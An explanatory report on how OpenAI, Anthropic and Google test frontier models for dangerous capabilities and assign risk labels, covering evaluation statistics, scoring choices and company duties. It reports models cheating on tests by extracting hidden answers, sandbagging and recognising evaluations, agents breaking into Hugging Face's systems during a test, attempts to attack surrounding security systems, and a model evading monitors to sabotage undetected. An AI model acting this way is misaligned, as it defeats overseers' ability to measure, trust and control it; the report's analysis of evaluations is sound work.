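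In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 out of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported success in 6 out of 10 runs for a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models most often compared on this test, have no matching labels. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

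GPT-5.5 has three published scores: 1 out of 10 in OpenAI's system card for the model, 3 out of 10 from AISI in May, and 2 out of 10 in OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6. Neither organisation explains the differences alongside the figures. Anterola and colleagues use 2 out of 10 and attribute it to the GPT-5.5 card, which gives 1. If the scores come from three separate sets of ten runs, chance could easily explain the differences, since a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would score 1, 2 or 3 in about 77 percent of such sets.

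| Model | Reported by | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, July 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
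| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

Each interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with a score. For 2 out of 10, the lower limit is the rate at which a model would succeed two or more times in only 2.5 percent of sets of ten runs, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would succeed two or fewer times in the same percentage of sets. The intervals are wide because each score is based on only ten runs.

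The intervals for 2 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the two models differ. Fisher's exact test addresses that more directly. If the models were equally good at the attack, their 8 successes in 20 runs would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 6 by chance about 17 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.17). Researchers conventionally require a figure below 5 percent to call a difference statistically significant.

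The two models may still differ, because a test with ten runs each misses most real differences of this size. If the models' true success rates were 20 and 60 percent, only about one such comparison in four would give a significant result. With twenty runs each and the same proportions, 4 successes against 12, the p-value would fall to about 0.02.

Whether Sol's score is significantly different from GPT-5.5's can depend on which of GPT-5.5's three scores is used. Sol's 7 out of 10 gives p ≈ 0.02 against a score of 1, 0.07 against 2, and 0.18 against 3. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 could also be chance (p ≈ 0.37), although AISI had another reason to think the newer checkpoint was stronger. It was the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 out of 10 runs.

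Ten runs per model can distinguish models with very different success rates. A model that succeeds 5 times out of 10 is significantly better than one that never succeeds. But a score of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of several older models as below 5 percent because they never completed the attack. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31 percent, and the upper limit of the confidence interval falls below 5 percent only after 72 failures without a success. AISI ran one of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, only five times with the full computing budget, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 52 percent.

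Counting completed steps gets more information from the same runs than counting complete attacks, because a run that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at the start. In ten runs each with the same budget, the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview completed the attack 3 times and Opus 4.6 never did, but that difference would give a p-value of about 0.21, so the gap in average steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger.

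Even a perfect score on AISI's network would not show that a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which is one way to reach OpenAI's High threshold. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, when given access and told to do so. On another simulated network with more protection, including antivirus software on every machine, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 out of 10 runs but never finished. AISI considers the two networks similar in difficulty overall.

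Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many cyber thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow attack scenarios and are weakly linked to real-world evidence.

### Budgets, harnesses and scoring

A model's score also depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it may process. On AISI's simulated attack, performance improved by up to 59 percent when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, according to research that Anterola and colleagues cite. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so a model that fails at that limit might succeed for an attacker willing to pay for more.

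AISI sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. It allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what new models can do. When it removes the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer estimate the length of task at which they start to fail. A developer deciding on a label instead wants to know the most that a determined user could get out of the model, and the best setup for finding that out may differ between models.

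Drawing out a model's full ability, known as elicitation, takes skill as well as computing power. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in its elicitation during earlier tests. Weak elicitation can make a capable model score like a weak one, and a label based on that score would be too low.

The test harness, the software and tools a model works with during a test, also affects its score. CyberGym is a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real security flaws. In the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, the best published result on the full set is about 20 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on a subset in OpenAI's internal harness. The two results differ in model, tasks and harness, so we can't tell from them how much better GPT-5.5 is.

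METR's measurements show that a model's score can change even when the model stays the same. METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. After METR introduced new tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent (METR, 2026).

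Testers also have to decide what counts as success. When METR tested Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but so few long tasks remained that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

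There are arguments for each rule. Someone who cheats in an exam hasn't shown that they know the subject, which supports counting cheating as failure. But finding a hidden answer through a flaw in the software takes ability, and that ability would be useful to an attacker. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion might think it came from METR's own measurement.

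Cheating rates vary with the test. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. But in AISI's cyber tests, Sol attempted to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.5, in 12 percent of samples compared with 15 percent. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

Ordinary scoring choices can also hide progress. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems, has an easier version with one correct answer to pick and a harder version that requires finding every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the results for two OpenAI models. o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59 percent on the easier version, but on the harder version the score rose from 35 percent for o1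 to 44 percent for o3.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 percent with one attempt at each task, and 90.5 percent when one success in five attempts was enough. The five-attempt score is more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again, and the single-attempt score is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the target. A reader who compared one company's single-attempt score with another's five-attempt score might mistake the effect of the scoring rule for a difference in ability.

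### Tests that are too easy, and tests nobody else can see

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Scores on Cybench, a public set of cyber challenges, have reached about 93 percent, so Anterola and colleagues exclude it from their proposed measures. AISI's shorter cyber tasks are nearly saturated too. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

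A saturated test can show that a model has passed the level it tests, but it can't show how far past that level the model is or rule out that the model has reached a higher threshold. Developers therefore keep replacing their tests, which makes labels from different years harder to compare. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench, a test of software engineering in the company's own code, because models were close to saturating it.

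A low score can come from a bad test. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 research and engineering problems that had each held up OpenAI's staff for at least a day. The best of the three models in GPT-5.5's system card scored 5.8 percent, and the test was part of the evidence OpenAI used to rule out a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped the test in the next card because it had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. The other tests may have been enough to justify the earlier conclusion, but the low score was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

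Outsiders could not have found that fault, because the test problems were private. Companies have good reasons to keep tests private. Questions about weapons may be dangerous to publish, and a future model that saw the answers in its training data could score well without having the ability. Reed and colleagues cite a 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Without a sample question, a reader can't tell whether the test asks for textbook facts or for the kind of planning that would help an attacker. An outside institute with its own secret questions could avoid both problems if it ran them on several companies' models under the same conditions.

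### Models that recognise a test

Some models' reasoning now includes remarks that they may be taking a test. Such a model might deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better in a test of its conduct than in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 voiced at least moderate awareness of alignment testing in 22.1 percent of samples, compared with 17.3 percent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 percent for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 was also the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any task in one group of Apollo's tests. This result is less reassuring because the model showed signs of recognising similar tests. In another sandbagging test, where it had an incentive to score below 50 percent, it scored 99.6 percent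 but voiced awareness of being tested in 52 percent of samples, some of which named the test as a "sandbagging/deception eval".

Apollo measured an awareness rate of 16 percent for Sol and 43 percent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, according to the GPT-5.6 card. The GPT-5.5 rate is almost double the 22.1 percent in that model's own card. The checkpoints, tasks or cut-off for awareness may have differed, so even two awareness rates for the same model aren't necessarily comparable. AISI tested whether models sabotage safety research and found lower awareness rates for Sol, 3.2 percent when the model started from scratch and 9 percent when it continued work in which sabotage had already occurred.

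If a model mentions being tested less often, that isn't clearly good news, because it may recognise a test without saying so. Similarly, METR might become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less than Sol, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol cheated and concealed things, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. A developer that relies on good behaviour in tests to support a "low" risk rating therefore needs other evidence that the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is checking.

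### Reporting standards and how far developers meet them

A reader can allow for many of these differences if the developer reports them. In August 2025, after consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test relates to, how it built and scored the test, and what result would show that a model does or doesn't have the ability. It should also name the exact version tested, describe the safeguards and elicitation, and report the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human or other baseline. It should also explain what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether anyone disagreed.

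Each item in STREAM can be fully met, partly met or unmet. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body and include a statement from that body. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test. It also leaves out red-teaming and human trials, which in biology may be the stronger evidence.

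Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 items they counted, 7 were not even partly met by any report. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

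Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the specific conditions that would have changed its conclusion. The scoring involved some judgement, but two of the researchers assessed most tests independently, and the companies could object before the results were final.

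STREAM states that it should extend easily to cybersecurity, so it is fair to ask for the same details about AISI's simulated attack. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported the number of runs, the 100-million-token limit and that AISI had a version with reduced refusals. In the corresponding part of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gave the number of runs but not the token limit or whether AISI had such a version. It also reported that Sol scored 95 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks, without stating how many attempts the model had at each. A reader who wants to compare Sol's 7 complete attacks with Mythos Preview's 6 has to assume that AISI tested both models under the same conditions.

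## How do developers decide which label a model gets?

Someone at the company has to decide whether the test scores, expert opinions and any trials show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the evidence is often consistent with either answer. Two developers with the same definitions and results could still choose different labels if one requires proof that a model is dangerous before applying the stricter label and the other applies it unless the model is proven safe.

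### Who makes the decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests for dangerous abilities. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have the ability. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

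If all the scores are below their indicative thresholds, the group may stop there. If scores are higher, the group still doesn't have to conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, because it uses "holistic judgment" and also considers, for example, how sound the tests were. The framework has no rule for what to do if the deep dive is inconclusive too.

The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse a decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair.

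The person who decides on the label also answers for the company's commercial results. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Even a conscientious executive therefore has some reason to prefer the lower label when the evidence is evenly balanced.

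Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the company had shown that a model was unlikely to have crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's reasoning in a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers don't let the trust set a label.

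Google's February 2025 framework assigned internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, to approve the company's response when a model set off an early warning. None of the three companies lets an outside body make the final decision.

### One result, two labels

Suppose two companies both set a threshold at tripling novices' success rate on a dangerous laboratory task, and both have the results of the same trial. Four of the 20 novices working with ordinary tools succeed, compared with nine of the 20 working with the model, a success rate 2.25 times as high. But with so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.8 to 6.1 (using the standard approximation for a ratio of two proportions). The model might not help at all, or it might multiply a novice's chances by six.

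The first company gives a model the higher label only if it can show that the model has crossed the threshold of 3. The lower end of the interval is 0.8, which is below 3, so the model gets the lower label. The second company gives the higher label unless it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The upper end of the interval is 6.1, which is above 3, so the same model gets the higher label.

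If each group had 300 people and the success rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 1.7 and 2.9. Both companies would then give the model the lower label.

The two rules also give companies different incentives. If a company applies the higher label only after tests prove danger, it can avoid that label by running small or weak tests, which seldom prove anything. If it must rule out the danger instead, it has a reason to pay for the larger trial, because it can't clear the model otherwise.

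The cautious rule is also easier to justify when the possible harm is very large. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected loss if it has and the company doesn't apply the safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Applying the safeguards is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If the loss is 99 times the cost, the company should apply them whenever *p* is above 1 percent, not only when it is above 50 percent.

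However, safeguards against biological and cyber misuse also block legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, triggers about 55 percent fewer blocks on legitimate requests, which suggests there were a fair number of them before.

A precautionary label also carries less information, because it covers both models that have the ability and models that a better test would have cleared. As models saturate the quick tests, a company that follows the cautious rule will eventually label nearly every new model. The calculation above supports applying the safeguards early, but it doesn't require the company to announce that the model has crossed the threshold. The company could apply the safeguards and say that it doesn't know whether the model has crossed it.

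Real decisions are less mechanical than this, and companies have other ways of allowing for uncertainty, such as a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, so that they would give warning before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

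OpenAI treats the result of any round of testing as a lower bound on what people may eventually get a model to do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the company can use a cautious upper estimate of its real ability.

### The biological cases of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standards on May 22, 2025, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed this threshold, but it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. On the same day, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 standards.

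OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were getting close to High in biology, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. On July 17 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same on August 7 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Both times, OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

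Google, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's Critical Capability Level for uplift in this domain. The model gave accurate and sometimes usable information, but Google found that its answers were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to make attackers with low to medium resources significantly more capable.

By the companies' own accounts, nobody had shown that any of these four models had crossed a threshold. If all three companies had required proof before applying the higher label, all four models would have had the lower one. The companies disagreed only on whether they could rule out the danger, and Google alone thought it could.

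Gemini 3 Pro may have been less useful to an attacker. But Google also used its own tests and judges, and its threshold requires additional expected harm at severe scale, which is more than helping a novice make a known agent. We can't separate these explanations without running the same tests on all four models, so the labels don't show that Gemini 3 Pro knew less biology than ChatGPT agent, which came out four months earlier.

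Comparisons within one company are more reliable. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same time against the same threshold, and could rule out a crossing for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. That is fair evidence that Opus 4 was the more capable of the two in this domain, even though Anthropic hadn't shown that it had crossed the threshold.

When other people repeat a label, they tend to leave out that it was precautionary. In December 2025, Axios reported that ChatGPT agent had rated High, but did not mention that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence.

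### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic faced similar uncertainty over automated research in February 2026 but gave the lower label. The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

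On February 10, Anthropic announced it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The decision would get harder as models improve. A benchmark can show that a model fails at important parts of a junior researcher's job, such as fixing an experiment that has gone wrong, and a model that fails at those clearly can't do the whole job. Once it passes, somebody has to judge whether it could also choose sensible experiments, notice its own mistakes and keep working for weeks without help. Fixed tests measure little of this, so the decision depends increasingly on the opinions of people who work with the model. Those people are Anthropic's own researchers, and others at the company might weigh the same experience differently.

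In addition to making that judgement, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 when it announced the model. At the launch of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic therefore did something close to what the higher label would have required, while keeping the lower label.

This separates the protective step from the claim about ability, which is sensible when the evidence is unclear. But it means Anthropic handled its doubts about AI research differently from its doubts about biology. In May 2025, it applied the higher standard because it couldn't rule out the biological danger. In February 2026, it still concluded that the model had not reached the AI research threshold, though with less confidence than before. Outsiders can't tell how much confidence Anthropic required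 in either case, because it gave no figure.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Some time before it tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had adopted the cautious default of assuming that each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Axios reported in December 2025 that the company was planning and evaluating on that basis. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable systems, GPT-5 had scored 27 percent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 percent in November.

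In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a High label for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated attack, though the test had too few runs to prove it was the stronger model.

Mythos Preview nevertheless triggered no cyber threshold, because Anthropic didn't have one. Anterola and colleagues point out that, before dropping cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, the company had never decided where to set a threshold or which safeguards crossing it would require. It kept testing its models' hacking ability, but no score could have led to a label.

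OpenAI would very probably have labelled Mythos Preview High if it had assessed the model. It gave that label to a model that did no better on the shared test, and it was working on the assumption that any new model might reach High. So the two models have different labels because of the companies' policies.

Anthropic did, however, keep Mythos Preview off general release and offer it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release with safeguards. Mythos Preview, which had no cyber label, was therefore much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach than GPT-5.5, which was labelled High.

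Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* compares Glasswing with OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Google's arrangement for vetted defenders. It concludes that all three laboratories independently decided not to make their most cyber-capable configurations generally available. The configurations businesses can buy are therefore somewhat less capable than the laboratories know their models to be.

Developers still restrict access to some models. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cyber and biology safeguards. Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass one of its verification programmes and to enterprise customers through its Claude Security product. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google gave cyber defenders the first access to Gemini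 4 Carbon through a programme called Fairwind. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

The three companies treat their strongest cyber models more alike than their labels suggest. An access limit also can't be used as a capability label. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, share one underlying model, so a label for underlying ability should be the same for both, although very different groups of people can use them.

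### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI moved from a precautionary judgement about Astra to a positive finding in 25 days. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and preliminary evaluations from the previous few days. It tightened its controls on the model immediately, without waiting for a firmer answer.

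By September 1, OpenAI had gathered enough evidence to designate Astra Critical. In the system card for the public release, OpenAI (2026) called Astra its first model to reach that level.

OpenAI's choice of verb often shows whether a label is precautionary. In the GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but stated directly that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as having been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold" in cybersecurity, leaving out the word that had shown the label might be precautionary. The original system card is therefore a better guide to how firm a label is than a later summary.

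OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is more definite. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI determines that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both "meet" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also finds that Astra, but not Sol, meets High in AI self-improvement, which makes Astra the first model OpenAI has released with that rating.

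The firmer wording in biology is a little surprising, because Mowshowitz notes that scores on the tests for High fell slightly. OpenAI may have gathered other evidence since GPT-5.6, or it may only have changed its phrasing.

Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve Critical in biology but isn't confident that they don't, partly because models may recognise tests and underperform on them. Uncertainty like his would leave the label at High if the rule required proof of danger. But if OpenAI's own experts shared that uncertainty, it could be a reason to treat the models as Critical in biology as well, under the rule the company applied to Astra in August. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much uncertainty is enough to justify the higher label.

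### The latest designations

The table covers the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released by late November 2026. "Demonstrated" means the developer itself found that the model meets the threshold, and "precautionary" would mean it treats the model as if it did. "Not stated" means coverage of the launch gave no designation. It doesn't mean the developer found the model to be below its thresholds.

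| Developer | Model | Release date | Danger | Designation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Cyberattack | Critical | Demonstrated |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons | High | Demonstrated |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | AI self-improvement | High | Demonstrated |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | Cyberattack | None possible, as the policy has no cyber threshold | Not applicable |
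| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10, 2026 | All domains in Google's framework | Not stated | Not stated |

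## What does a label oblige a developer to do?

Most capability labels come with duties that the developer sets for itself. OpenAI's rules, for example, bar it from releasing a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient, and the label doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will work.

### Duties at each threshold

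The table lists the main duties at three companies. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 framework. Anthropic's come from version 3.0 of its policy, as Williams and Freund summarise it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI. Google's come from the February 2025 edition of its framework. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the relevant passages.

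| Threshold | Against misuse | Against theft of the weights | Limits on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | At least the ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 security | No commitment to pause |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Relevant roadmap goals, not binding | Relevant roadmap goals, not binding | No commitment to pause |
| OpenAI: High in biology or cyber | Safeguards to a "High standard" before external release | Security to a "High standard" | No release until the risk is sufficiently low |
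| OpenAI: High in AI self-improvement | None listed for this threshold | Security to a "High standard" | No release until the risk is sufficiently low |
| OpenAI: Critical in any domain | Safeguards to a Critical standard, not yet defined | Security to a Critical standard, not yet defined | No further development until OpenAI has specified the standard |
| Google: Critical Capability Levels for misuse | Chosen for each model and risk | One of several levels, matched to the risk | No general release until an internal body accepts the safety case |

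Anthropic's duty for models that could help a science graduate make a known chemical or biological weapon is the most concrete, because the protections already exist. They include classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic has fewer firm duties for models that could automate AI research by replacing its own researchers. For these, it commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans that it calls nonbinding.

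OpenAI is more specific about security than about misuse. For High models it requires security measures including multi-factor authentication, security staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits, but it doesn't specify which attackers these measures must keep out. For misuse, it only gives examples of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and restricting access to trusted customers. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it specifies no level of assurance. A filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9 percent could both pass.

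The High label in AI self-improvement requires only better security, because OpenAI is concerned about faster research inside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model with that label, and the required safeguards included no limits on who could use it. OpenAI also added monitoring and alignment checks, but Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough when they mattered most.

### OpenAI's Critical rule and the release of Astra

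If a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also keep the risk of severe harm sufficiently low during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework doesn't define the Critical standard, so a reader in 2025 couldn't tell what OpenAI would have to do to end a halt. OpenAI had no model at that level when it wrote the rule, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

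OpenAI's first pauses followed an accident with other models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training.

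On August 7, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. It then paused internal work on the model, but only where that work didn't yet meet the company's new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough systems. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

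A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run. The company restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend them later to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The general release began on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

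OpenAI published some evidence for its confidence. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra complied with the rest, about one in twelve, although the classifiers might have caught some of them. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing them. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

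However, OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to contain Astra, and that safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

A reader of the 2025 rule could have predicted that OpenAI would add safeguards during development and release Astra once its leaders found them sufficient. But the word "halt" would probably have led the reader to expect all development to stop, and some continued. OpenAI may still have followed the rule, because it didn't find that Astra had reached Critical until the day it declared the safeguards sufficient. On that reading, a company can avoid halting development by delaying the designation until its safeguards are ready.

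The rule also didn't specify how long the pauses would last, which training they would cover or which features OpenAI would restrict. OpenAI hadn't updated the framework by the time Astra reached Critical, despite its earlier expectation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still under way.

The label is also a poor guide to the strength of the safeguards on later models. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in November, but it had found them worse at resisting jailbreaks and had to adjust which high-risk requests they refused.

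### What happens if a rival does less

OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

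These conditions are stricter than matching the rival, but the last one provides little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could remove most of its own safeguards and still be more protective than the rival. The limit on overall risk would then be the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether that limit is met.

Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would also make a case to the US government for regulation.

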